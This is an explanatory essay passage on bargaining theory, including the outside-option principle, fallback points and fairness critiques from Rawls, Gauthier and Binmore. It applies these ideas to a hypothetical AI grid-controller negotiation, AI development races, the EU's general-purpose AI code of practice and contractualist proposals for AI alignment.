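The result is different if the talks might end against the parties' wishes. Suppose the pie doesn't shrink, but each refusal brings a 1% chance that the talks collapse, leaving A with 0.3 and B with nothing. A now risks less than B does when an offer is refused. The same kind of equations give A about 0.65, its share in the Nash solution with a fallback of (0.3, 0). A would also get about 0.65 if it earned income worth 0.3 of the pie for as long as the talks lasted.

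| When A receives the alternative | A's share if it is worth 0.3 | A's share if it is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| While talks stall, or if they collapse by accident | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Only if A chooses to leave | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Economists call the rule in the second row the outside-option principle. What a party gains by bluffing also depends on whether its alternative is the fallback or an exit. If A's alternative is the fallback, persuading B that it is worth 0.1 more always raises A's share by 0.05. If it is an exit worth 0.3, A gains nothing by exaggerating its value until B believes it is worth more than half the pie.

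The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the model above, A can leave only when it refuses an offer from B. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Bargaining and Markets* (1990) also considers a party that can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. An exit worth well under half the pie still makes no difference. But with an exit worth 0.6, A can end up with any share from 0.6 to nearly the whole pie, because its threat to leave if B refuses is believable if A expects to get no more than 0.6 by staying.

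### An experiment with real money

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two predictions in *An Outside Option Experiment*. Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by 10% after each refusal. One player in each pair could leave for a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4. Ignoring the small advantage of proposing first, the two theories predict these payments to that player:

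| Exit payment | Exit treated as the fallback | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.50 | £3.50 |
| £2 | £4.50 | £3.50 |
| £4 | £5.50 | £4.00 |

The outside-option principle predicted the results better. Deals clustered around an even split when leaving paid £0 or £2, and around £4 when leaving paid £4.

This is good evidence against treating every alternative as a fallback, but weaker evidence that people reason as the model assumes. Someone who thinks an even split is fair would also offer £3.50 when the exit pays £2, and would raise the offer to £4 when the other player would otherwise leave. The players also knew exactly what the exit paid, whereas a company can only guess what deploying its own AI system would be worth, and the other parties have to guess what the company thinks.

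### Exits on the grid

To apply the principle to the grid, suppose the old control room keeps running while the operator and the residents talk. Their fallback is then the status quo, (0.2, 0.6). If neither side can leave the talks, they agree on x = 0.62, a cap of 1 in 1,700, and the operator gets 0.62.

Suppose the operator could instead sell the grid to a company that would keep the old control room, leaving the residents with 0.6. Or it could leave the talks and switch on the uncapped controller described earlier, which is worth 0.8 to the operator and 0.1 to the residents.

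| Operator's alternative | Nash x and cap if it is an exit | Nash x and cap if it is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Sale worth 0.5 | 0.62, about 1 in 1,700 | 0.54, about 1 in 1,200 |
| Sale worth 0.7 | 0.55, about 1 in 1,200 | 0.46, about 1 in 820 |
| Uncapped controller worth 0.8 | 0.45, about 1 in 780 | 0.27, about 1 in 340 |

The lower sale price doesn't affect the cap, because the operator already gets more than that from the deal. With the uncapped controller, the residents must loosen the cap just enough for the operator to get 0.8. They still get 0.69, even though they would have only 0.1 if the operator left.

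The last row shows that the operator gets more if it can deploy during the talks. If the uncapped controller is already running, every month of delay gives the operator 0.8, so the controller is the fallback and the operator ends up with 0.93. If the operator must end the talks before it can deploy, it gets only 0.80. A standstill rule that bans new deployments until the talks finish would therefore tighten the cap from 1 in 340 to 1 in 780, while still letting the operator leave.

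The residents' alternatives work the same way. Backup generators that run while the parties talk improve the residents' fallback. A plan to disconnect from the grid permanently is an exit, and it tightens the cap only if it is worth more to them than the 0.86 they already expect.

### Joint ownership of an AI system

Exits are harder to handle when the parties share an AI system that will act for them over many years. Andrew Critch studied this case in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017), where two parties design a machine to serve them both. If neither finds the design attractive enough, they may build separate systems, which for two states could mean an arms race.

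Critch looks for Pareto optimal policies. When the parties hold the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. Critch proves that when their beliefs differ, the weights must change over time. At each step, the machine multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, so the party that predicts better gains influence.

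*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains the result with a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

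A party may refuse a Pareto-optimal policy, such as one that ignores Bob entirely. Critch therefore lists "BATNA dominance" first among the problems left to solve. It means that the chosen policy should give each party at least what it expects from its best alternative. Choosing weights does not always ensure this. Suppose engineers can certify only x = 0 and x = 1 on the grid. With equal weights, every lottery between them has the same total of 1, so a machine that maximises the total might pick x = 0 for certain and leave the residents with nothing. If the alternative is the old control room, only lotteries that give x = 1 a probability between 60% and 80% are acceptable to both parties.

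Critch suggests adjusting the parties' payoffs slightly so that the frontier is curved and each choice of weights picks out a single point. He warns that a party may exaggerate its BATNA to get a higher weight. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which summarises the work, also lists both problems among six that remain open.

Critch's BATNA dominance condition applies when the parties make the deal. If they can still leave later, the deal must also remain better than leaving as the evidence comes in. This further requirement is an inference from his theorem, and the cake example shows why it is hard to meet. If either party could leave for a payoff of 10, Bob would still sign before anyone sees the cake, because the bet is worth 27 to him. Once he sees a red cake, the deal is worth nothing to him and he would rather leave.

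Alice and Bob could guarantee each other an expected value of at least 10 whatever the colour. If the cake is red, the robot would give Alice all of it half the time and cut it in half otherwise, so Alice would expect 25 and Bob 10. If it is green, their positions would be reversed. Before they see the colour, each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. Ensuring that neither has a reason to leave lowers each one's expected value by 3.5, but both still expect more than they would from half a cake each.

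In the grid example, suppose the parties let a shared controller reset the strictness x every month instead of fixing it. They start with equal weights. The operator puts the chance of a line fault in any month at 10%, and the residents put it at 20%. The weighted sum of their payoffs is largest when x equals the residents' share of the total weight.

| Months without a fault | Residents' share of the weight | Blackout cap | Residents' payoff |
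|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 | about 1 in 520 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.20 | about 1 in 250 | 0.35 |

After five months without a fault, the residents would rather have the old control room, which is worth 0.6 to them. They had accepted the shared system because they expected faults that would shift the weight towards them. A fixed cap avoids this problem by committing the parties to one specification whatever happens, but it removes the bet that made the shared system look attractive to both.

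Critch doesn't recommend the shifting weights as a rule for real systems. He told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that his worst case is someone running the formula on people who agreed to it because of mistaken beliefs, since their influence would shrink with every observation. He sees a conflict between being fair to these people and getting everyone to cooperate.

He gave Filan another reason to care about efficiency. Negotiators rarely know each other's BATNAs, so any waste in a plan adds to the risk that someone will leave needlessly. On the grid, suppose a mediator thinks each party's exit is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. The probability that both stay is then the product of their payoffs, which is 25% for the coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1, and 56% for x = 0.5. The specification most likely to keep both parties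 is the Nash solution with a fallback of (0, 0), so the formula is useful here even though the parties would not receive (0, 0) if the talks failed.

### Racing as the alternative

For AI developers, the most important exit may be to stop cooperating on safety and race ahead. Appendix B of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) models this choice for two players. Each chooses between developing advanced AI in the mainstream way and "safe design", which means using it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

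An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with a mainstream system that causes no accident is worth 1, and losing to such a system is worth 0.1. Mainstream development has a 50% chance of an accident, compared with 0.6% for safe design. If only one player chooses safe design, that player has a 5% chance of winning the race. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance.

Safe design takes longer to pay off. For an initial period of T years, it earns only a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would earn, and after that it earns the full amount. With a yearly discount factor γ, the share of total value that safe design keeps is

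α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The appendix sets γ = 1/1.0533, based on the US interest rate at the time. With T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%, α is 0.66. The loser of a race won by safe design keeps 99% of the winner's payoff, because Dalrymple expects the winner to share control. The payoffs to a player are then:

| | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
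| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player who abandons safe design alone has a 95% chance of winning and then a 50% chance of avoiding an accident, which contributes 0.475. The 5% chance of losing to a safe system adds about 0.03, bringing the total to 0.51. Recalculating all four entries from the stated assumptions gives the same figures.

Under these assumptions, both players would rather race than design safely together when α is below about 0.28. Between 0.28 and 0.51, both would gain from cooperating, but each would gain more by leaving while the other stays (a prisoner's dilemma). Above 0.51, neither wants to leave if the other stays (a stag hunt).

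ARIA summarises the conditions for cooperation as less than 15 years of research and more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. The model doesn't quite support this at the limits of both conditions, T = 15 and α₀ = 5%, where α is 0.49 and a party still does better by leaving. Cooperation would need about 14 years at 5%, or about 9% at 15 years. The thesis puts current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, which gives α = 0.23. ARIA hopes a successful programme would shift them to 13 years and 6%, which gives 0.54, just above the threshold. The thesis's diagram puts the reality after a successful programme at 20% and its appendix puts it at 16.9%, but the difference barely changes α.

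Even above the threshold, a player needs some confidence that the other will choose safe design. With the payoffs in the table, safe design is the better choice only if that probability is more than about 57%. Otherwise the risk of ending up with 0.08 is too great.

The accident risk matters at least as much as the research time. With the other assumptions unchanged, a player facing a cooperative opponent does better by leaving if they believe mainstream AI has less than about a 34% chance of causing an accident. A developer who puts the risk at 20% would expect a payoff of 0.79 from leaving and 0.66 from staying. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which the appendix uses for people who give more weight to the distant future, the threshold falls to about 9%. Developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how hard it is to make AI safe, according to MIRI's summary, so one party may find leaving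 attractive when another thinks it would be disastrous.

The model also has two payoffs for failure. If the agreement collapses and both players race, each gets 0.28. If one leaves and the other keeps to safe design, the one who leaves gets 0.51, but only until the other reacts, since a player whose opponent races does better by racing too. The appendix doesn't cover reactions because each side chooses only once. If each could see the other leave and follow at once, leaving would be worth only 0.28, and cooperation could survive about 24 years of research even if safe design earned nothing in the meantime. Detecting departures early may therefore help an agreement as much as faster safety research.

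Suppose one developer is ahead and would win a race 80% of the time. A race is then worth 0.41 to the leader and 0.14 to the laggard. Suppose also that they can divide the combined value of joint safe design, about 1.31, in any way. If they keep racing while they negotiate, the race is their disagreement point, and the Nash solution gives the leader 0.79 and the laggard 0.52. If they pause during the talks and are otherwise alike, the race is only an outside option. Each then gets 0.66, which is more than the leader could expect from a race. Leaders therefore have a reason to resist a pause during negotiations.

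*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes that rival teams use a trusted third party to agree on who would probably win a race, then merge and give the likely winner slightly more influence. By the outside-option principle, the extra influence is necessary only if the likely winner would otherwise prefer to race. *ARCHES* also notes that standard company bylaws state how directors can leave if they can't resolve a disagreement. Partners in a shared AI system could similarly agree on exit terms in advance. For example, their contract could require anyone who leaves to give up access to the system, which would make leaving less attractive.

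### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

In the negotiations over the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, leaving the talks had different consequences from failing to agree. The code explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it over several drafts, with comments from developers, researchers, civil society groups and governments. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most capable models.

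If the process had failed, the developers would still have faced the Act's duties for new models, which were due to apply from 2 August 2025. If no adequate code was ready by then, the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. Every party's fallback was therefore the Act plus any rules the Commission wrote.

If a single company refused to sign, the code went ahead without it. The company still had to meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it was doing so. The Commission warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. A company could have avoided the duties only by keeping its models out of the EU market.

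OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

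The second draft of the text, in December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final version requires these developers to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

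The outside-option principle may explain the change. Each developer could refuse the code and comply with the Act in its own way, so the drafters could not make signing much more burdensome than complying independently without losing signatures. This is an inference, and the experts may also have changed their reading of the Act or responded to lobbying unrelated to anyone's willingness to leave.

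Meta's refusal shows only that Meta judged its exit better than signing, not that the exit was in fact better than the deal the other companies got. A company's judgment depends on how strictly it expects the Commission to treat companies that don't sign. Stricter enforcement of the Act would make refusal less attractive even if the code stayed the same, just as a fine for running an uncapped controller would lower the value of the operator's exit from the grid talks. If the fine cut that value from 0.8 to 0.6, the operator would prefer the deal it could get if it had no exit, and the cap would return to about 1 in 1,700.

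## Whether bargaining preserves unequal power

A party gets better terms if it is content with the status quo, can make a credible threat or has a good alternative to the deal. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because people's claims should not depend on their social position or their power to intimidate. A bargaining rule can treat both parties alike and still produce an unfair agreement if they started from unfair positions.

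Rawls was discussing an example from a 1954 lecture by Richard Braithwaite, who was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the jazz trumpet in neighbouring flats, and they can practise only at the same time of day. Luke would rather have silence than both instruments at once, while Matthew would rather have both instruments than silence. Braithwaite therefore gave Matthew 27 evenings out of 43 and Luke 16. Rawls replied that if Matthew played the drums and Luke played violin sonatas, the same reasoning could let Matthew play as often as he liked.

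The political philosopher Brian Barry opens *Theories of Justice* (1989) with these "noxious neighbors". He contrasts justice as mutual advantage, which measures gains from wherever the parties happen to start, with justice as impartiality, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone had equal standing. The economist Vittorio Pelligra, in *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, applies the contrast to a company that offers a poor town jobs and school funds if it accepts a polluting plant. Both sides gain, but the company can choose among dozens of towns, and this town's alternative is economic decline.

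Sen made a similar point about the Nash solution in 1970. Workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages to avoid starving, and correctly predicting their contract doesn't show that the contract is good. Sen argued in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) that families bargain too. A woman who would be destitute if her marriage ended is in a weak position, and she does even worse if the family undervalues her work or she has learned to put her own interests last.

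In the grid example, suppose the operator serves two towns whose residents have the same preferences over blackout caps. The old control room is worth 0.6 to residents of the first town, as before, but only 0.1 to residents of the second, after decades of neglect. It is worth 0.2 to the operator in both towns. The Nash cap is about 1 in 1,700 in the first town and 1 in 900 in the second, so the residents with the worse grid also get weaker protection.

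The neglected town gains 0.63 from its deal and the other town only 0.26, which someone could cite in defense of bargaining. The neglected town's gain is large only because it started with so little. Defenders and critics of bargaining disagree about whether to judge a deal's fairness by what it adds or by what people end up with.

### Bargaining weights

Correcting the fallback would not remove every effect of unequal power, because power can also enter through the bargaining weights. The weighted Nash solution maximises

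(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the parties' weights and add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution.

Unequal weights can come from unequal patience. In the haggling model described earlier, the pie shrank at the same rate for both parties. If delay costs them different amounts and they exchange offers quickly, the model leads to the weighted solution, with each party's weight inversely proportional to its cost of delay. Suppose a year's delay costs the operator 5% of the value of a deal and costs the residents 10%, perhaps because they face another winter of power cuts. The operator's weight is then 2/3. With the status quo as the fallback, the results are:

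| Operator's weight | Nash x | Blackout cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.62 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 2/3 | 0.55 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 9/10 | 0.44 | about 1 in 760 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.37 | about 1 in 540 |

The residents' right to refuse stops the cap from loosening further. Weights can cause inequality, but a mediator could also choose them to offset it, for instance by giving more weight to the side with more people. The parties would then have to bargain over the weights, and the stronger party would have the same advantages in those talks.

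### Why caution can be expensive

Suppose two parties divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral, so its payoff is simply the money it receives. The other's payoff is the square root of its money, which means it would find 25 for certain as good as a coin toss between 0 and 100. If the cautious party gets m, the Nash product is

√m × (100 − m)

Suppose two parties divide 100 units of money and get nothing if they disagree. The cautious party's utility is the square root of its share, m, and the other party's utility equals its own share. The Nash solution maximises √m(100 − m), which gives the cautious party about 33, the same share it would get with linear utility and a bargaining weight of 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that, when the outcomes themselves involve no risk, both solutions give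 a party more when its opponent is more risk-averse.

Poorer parties may be more cautious because they have less to fall back on. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each values every doubling of its total wealth equally. If one owns 10 and the other owns 1,000, the Nash solution gives the poorer party 35 and the richer party 65. If the poorer party owned only 1, it would get 24. The split is unequal even though both parties have the same attitude to money and neither has threatened the other.

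Risk aversion can instead help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than no agreement. Suppose two parties bargain over their chances of winning an indivisible prize of 100, and each gets 30 for certain if talks fail. If both are risk-neutral, they settle on 50% each. If one party's utility is the square root of its winnings, the certain 30 is worth about 0.55 to it on a scale where the prize is worth 1, compared with 0.30 for the other party. The risk-averse party then gets a 62% chance, because the other must offer better odds to persuade it to give up the certain 30 for a gamble.

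In safety negotiations, an agreement often carries a risk of leaving a party worse off than no agreement would. For example, residents who give up an old control room for an AI controller accept some chance of a blackout that the old system would have prevented. Their caution can help them in the negotiation if the old system is tolerable.

The result also depends on the bargaining procedure. Martin Osborne modeled the bargaining process, instead of using a formula for its outcome, and found that a party can be worse off when its opponent is more risk-averse. A party may even want to seem more cautious than it is. In laboratory tests, risk aversion had the predicted effect, but focal points such as an obvious even split may have mattered more. I would therefore treat the one-third result as a warning about the formula rather than an estimate of what cautious people lose in practice.

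### Negotiating as a group

Three equal parties who divide 1 under the Nash solution get a third each. If two of them merge and negotiate as one, each side gets half, so the merged pair's share falls from two thirds to one half. The economist John Harsanyi drew attention to this puzzle, which seems to contradict the experience of trade unions.

The pair loses by merging because it gives up a veto. Before the merger, each person could refuse the deal, and the formula counted each person's gain. For the same reason, the grid's residents would gain by splitting into two identical groups with a veto each. With the status quo as the fallback, the split would raise x from 0.62 to 0.69, which corresponds to a cap of about 1 in 2,400.

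Unions gain strength in two ways that the example leaves out. An employer who needs only some of the workers can play them off against one another unless they bargain together, and a strike by all of them hurts the employer more than one resignation. Merging helps when the opponent could otherwise do without some of the members, or when acting together leaves the opponent worse off if talks fail. If everyone's consent is already necessary, the residents gain neither advantage by merging.

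A group might also threaten to make its own deal. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a rule that treats such threats as limits on which agreements are acceptable, much as the outside-option principle treats an exit. Suppose two of the three parties could obtain half of the total, a quarter each, by themselves. An equal split already gives them a third each, so their threat changes nothing. If each instead had that quarter as a fallback, the three would divide the remaining half equally and the pair would end up with five sixths of the total.

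### When power over the fallback also divides the gains

In Nash's theory, power sets the fallback but does not affect how the parties divide the gains from agreement, unless someone adds weights. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, argue that this is inconsistent because whatever makes one side stronger in a fight should also affect how the parties divide those gains.

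In one example, two siblings inherit ten euros. If they went to court, they would spend seven euros on lawyers and other costs, and the stronger sibling would end up with two euros and the weaker with one. Both should therefore accept a partial deal that guarantees them these amounts, which leaves seven euros in dispute. If they fought over those, the stronger sibling would again get about twice as much as the weaker, so they can agree on another partial deal. Repeating the argument until nothing is left gives the stronger sibling 6.67 euros and the weaker 3.33. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would instead split the seven euros left after the first deal equally, giving 5.50 and 4.50.

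When the parties divide a sum of money and a fight always wastes the same share of it, this result matches the weighted Nash solution, with weights (here 2/3 and 1/3) proportional to what each party would get from the fight. The argument fails if fighting destroys everything, because there would then be no first partial deal to build on.

Esteban and Sákovics support this with a model, not with data on real disputes. They describe which agreements people can reach without claiming that those agreements are just, and they reserve moral judgement for the conditions in which the talks began. If they are right, the ordinary Nash solution understates how much an unequal start matters.

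### People with no seat

All these formulas leave out anyone who doesn't take part in the negotiation. Suppose the hospital from the earlier three-party talks depends on the grid, but nobody invites it. The cap is then about 1 in 1,700, instead of the 1 in 2,200 it would be if the hospital took part.

Some people can't take part in the bargaining at all. Someone born in twenty years will live with the specification but can neither refuse it nor offer anything in return. David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) built a moral theory on bargaining, accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and the unborn. Barry's impartial principles can include them, because a principle can be unreasonable from someone's point of view even if they can't object.

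The person in each seat also needs to represent the right interests. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn that if most of the people who label training data are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing labellers from the people most directly affected, who tend to know more about the harm. On the grid, this might mean giving separate seats to people who depend on electrical medical equipment, whose interests a residents' association could easily overlook.

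### Gauthier's corrected starting point

Gauthier agreed that a bargain made from a coerced position has no moral force. He imagined slaves who agree to keep working if their masters stop beating them. Once the masters put away their whips, he argued, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving them. A lasting agreement therefore has to start from a position that nobody reached by making others worse off. The test is to compare each party's position with what it would have been without the other.

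In the grid example, this removes the operator's gain from installing an uncapped controller before the talks. That controller is worth 0.8 to the operator and 0.1 to the residents. The parties would instead bargain with the old control room as the disagreement point. Gauthier's bargaining rule gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when there are two parties, and the cap would tighten from about 1 in 350 to about 1 in 1,700.

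The test helps the neglected town less. The operator let its control room decay, but without the operator the town might have had no grid at all. If having no grid is worth 0 to both, the corrected fallback is (0, 0) and the cap is 1 in 1,000, only slightly stricter than the 1 in 900 the town would get without the correction. In the first town, where the old control room works well, the same comparison would loosen the cap from 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 1,000. Gauthier's correction removes advantages that one party gained by harming another, but it does not remove poverty that no party caused.

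The random-dictator lottery also gives the parties equal starting points because it ignores what they hold today, but it has its own dangers when some of them are hostile.

Marco Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, defends the Nash solution without changing the fallback. He uses a principle that would rank gains of 2 and 5 above gains of 4 and 1, whoever receives them, because both the larger and the smaller gain are higher. If this principle replaces Nash's disputed condition about unchosen options, and the result doesn't depend on the parties' payoff scales, the Nash solution follows. But the principle is impartial only about gains above the fallback. It lets the residents of the two towns swap their gains while each town keeps its old control room, so it doesn't answer Rawls's objection.

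### Fairness that rests on power

A different reply accepts that power matters and questions whether fairness could ever ignore it. Binmore argued in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), a lecture given in 2006, that fairness evolved to keep people's power in balance and would be an empty ideal without some power behind it. His evidence is the hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, which had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, quite equally. But people hid food when they thought they could get away with it, and mostly shared because the others would punish them if they didn't. In some groups, anyone could take food from a person who seemed to have too much, and the owner could not stop them if the rest of the group agreed.

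Binmore concludes that a fairness norm lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by breaking it while the others follow it. He illustrates the limits of such norms with the two kinds of game that arose in the race between AI developers. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, no fairness norm can sustain cooperation. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so a norm can help the players settle on the better one.

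Binmore's account doesn't simply endorse whatever the strong can get. He thinks everyday fairness has the structure of Rawls's original position, in which people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance" without knowing who they will be. In his longer work he argues that they can't use a lottery to decide who benefits, because the loser would demand another draw. They would instead choose something like the equal-gains solution, with a scale for comparing one person's gains with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* reports that Binmore showed this to be equivalent to a principle of Aristotle's.

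The cap depends on the scale used to compare the parties' gains. If equal units count equally, the status-quo fallback gives the grid a cap of 1 in 2,500. If the residents must gain two units for each unit the operator gains, x is 0.79 and the cap is about 1 in 3,800. These scales differ from the exponents in the weighted Nash solution, which weight relative changes in each party's gain.

Binmore also limits his claim to small problems, such as who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes. He says our sense of fairness did not evolve to organise a nation state, and doubts that societies since the rise of farming share universal principles. A negotiation over a national grid, or over an AI system that affects several countries, is far outside that scope. His argument about stability still applies, but the evidence from foragers gives little reason to expect that powerful parties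 will share.

### Contractualist proposals for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system should maximise everyone's combined preferences. They propose a contractualist approach, in which the affected people negotiate and agree on the standards a system should follow, with different standards for different kinds of system. This requires less of each developer than impartial benevolence would, since self-interested parties can benefit from the agreement.

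Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss two conceptions of a fair agreement. On the first, which follows Gauthier and Binmore, an agreement is fair if everyone benefits relative to an "originally fair bargaining position" and it meets further conditions that treat the parties symmetrically. On the second, which follows Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, each person is owed a justification that they could not reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the second but leave the details for later work, so a team that wanted to compute the grid's cap would still have to choose a fallback.

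Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree can often run separate AI systems, each following its owner's goals. People who do this miss only the gains from cooperation. This works for writing assistants but not for the grid, where one cap applies to everyone. When one party's system can seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards, but they admit that the outcome could be exploitative.

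Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling take a related view in a 2025 paper that treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that AI systems should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process and that people with different values could accept. In their view, it isn't enough for a system to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because those aims don't justify its behaviour to everyone it affects. Their approach moves attention from the parties' power to the quality of the process. But the process still needs a rule for what happens if it produces no principles, and that rule will favour somebody.

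Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in 2023. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Some knew whether they were well or badly placed in the group, and others chose behind the veil, before finding out. Those behind the veil more often chose to have the assistant help the worst-off, and more often gave fairness as their reason. Participants' attitudes to risk and their politics didn't adequately explain the difference. People who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to stand by their choice once they learned their position and had a selfish reason to change it.

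In the two-town example, the operator's managers and the residents would both prefer a single cap of about 1 in 1,300, at x = 0.55, if they didn't know which town they would be in. Their expected payoffs would rise by only about 0.005 each, but the neglected town would no longer have the weaker protection. The evidence for the method comes from participants who had little at stake and could not leave and take the assistant with them, whereas an electricity company already knows which side it is on.

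### Simulating the bargain

An AI system can't consult everyone it might affect each time it acts. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it approximate the agreement those people would reach, putting in more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. The approximations range from following an established rule to simulating a negotiation.

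One way they formalise this is to measure the benefit of an arrangement by its Nash product, with each person's gain Δuᵢ measured from a "non-cooperative baseline". The system then chooses the method m with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method finds and C is the cost of finding it. Subtracting a cost makes the payoff scales matter. If one party's payoffs double, the Nash solution stays the same, but the product doubles while the cost does not, so the system may switch to a more expensive method although nobody's preferences have changed.

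The choice of baseline also remains open. Elsewhere in the paper, Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit as doing better than one's best outside option, provided the agreement involves no deception, manipulation or coercion. This would exclude the operator's threats but not the neglected town's poverty. A party's best outside option may also differ from its payoff while talks stall.

Levine and colleagues gave four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. They had developed the method on 130 simpler stories in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbour who is away and can't be reached. In the easy stories, the harm is large and the money trivial, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains. In the hard ones, the harm is slight and the reward enormous,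 such as $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one. The researchers labelled keeping the rule as correct in every easy story and breaking it as correct in every hard one.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no only | Good, but lower on hard stories | Very short |
| Follow simple rules | High on easy stories, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Almost perfect on both | Longest |
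| Choose between rules and negotiation | High on easy stories, with more use of negotiation on hard ones | In between |

The smallest model, o4-mini, gained most from choosing its method. The experiment shows that these models can follow the different instructions and that a simulated negotiation takes more computation. It is weaker evidence that they can predict what people would agree to, because the negotiation prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit and the labels rewarded the same thing.

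The prompt also had the models imagine that everyone was present, with perfect information and unlimited time, but it didn't specify what anyone would get if the talks failed. In the Hank stories, a real neighbour with a right to refuse could ask for a share of the money. If both valued money at face value and ignored the cost of a flower, the Nash solution would give the neighbour $500,000. The models only had to say whether Hank could go ahead, so the simulated agreement could permit the act without the neighbour being paid anything. If an AI system simulated the grid talks in this way, it might conclude that residents would consent to a looser cap in return for lower bills, even though nobody had lowered their bills.

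### If the parties can defect

An idealised fallback shows what the parties ought to have bargained from, but it doesn't change their real alternatives. The strongest practical objection to Rawls and Barry is that a powerful party won't join an agreement that leaves it worse off than staying out. If the parties compute the grid deal with the old control room as the fallback, as Gauthier would, an operator that can still leave and switch on its uncapped controller would refuse the resulting cap of 1 in 1,700.

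The residents could keep the idealised fallback for dividing the gains and treat the operator's exit only as a limit, as under the outside-option principle. They would then get 0.69, rather than the 0.46 they would get if the uncapped controller were the fallback. The idealised fallback therefore still helps them if the operator accepts it as the basis for the talks.

A party may also sign and then break its word. Thomas Hobbes's character the Foole asks why anyone should keep a promise once the other side has kept theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this out as a game in which Claudia moves first and Laura second. Laura does best by cheating if Claudia keeps her promise. Claudia foresees this and doesn't keep hers either, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Residents who give planning consent before the new controller starts are in Claudia's position. A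 formal certificate would let them confirm that the controller meets the agreed cap, but the operator could later replace it with another controller.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want norms and institutions that penalize defection or withdrawal, and suggest that AI systems might help enforce them. This would make fairer agreements stable, but someone has to set up the enforcement before the stronger party has a reason to accept such agreements. The operator might agree to inspections and automatic fines while it still needs planning consent. Once the controller is running, the residents would have much less to offer in return.

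## Veto rights in place of a fallback point

The people affected could decide which options each group may rule out, with each group's blocking power proportional to its size. If the rule always leaves at least one option, nobody has to say what each party would get without a deal.

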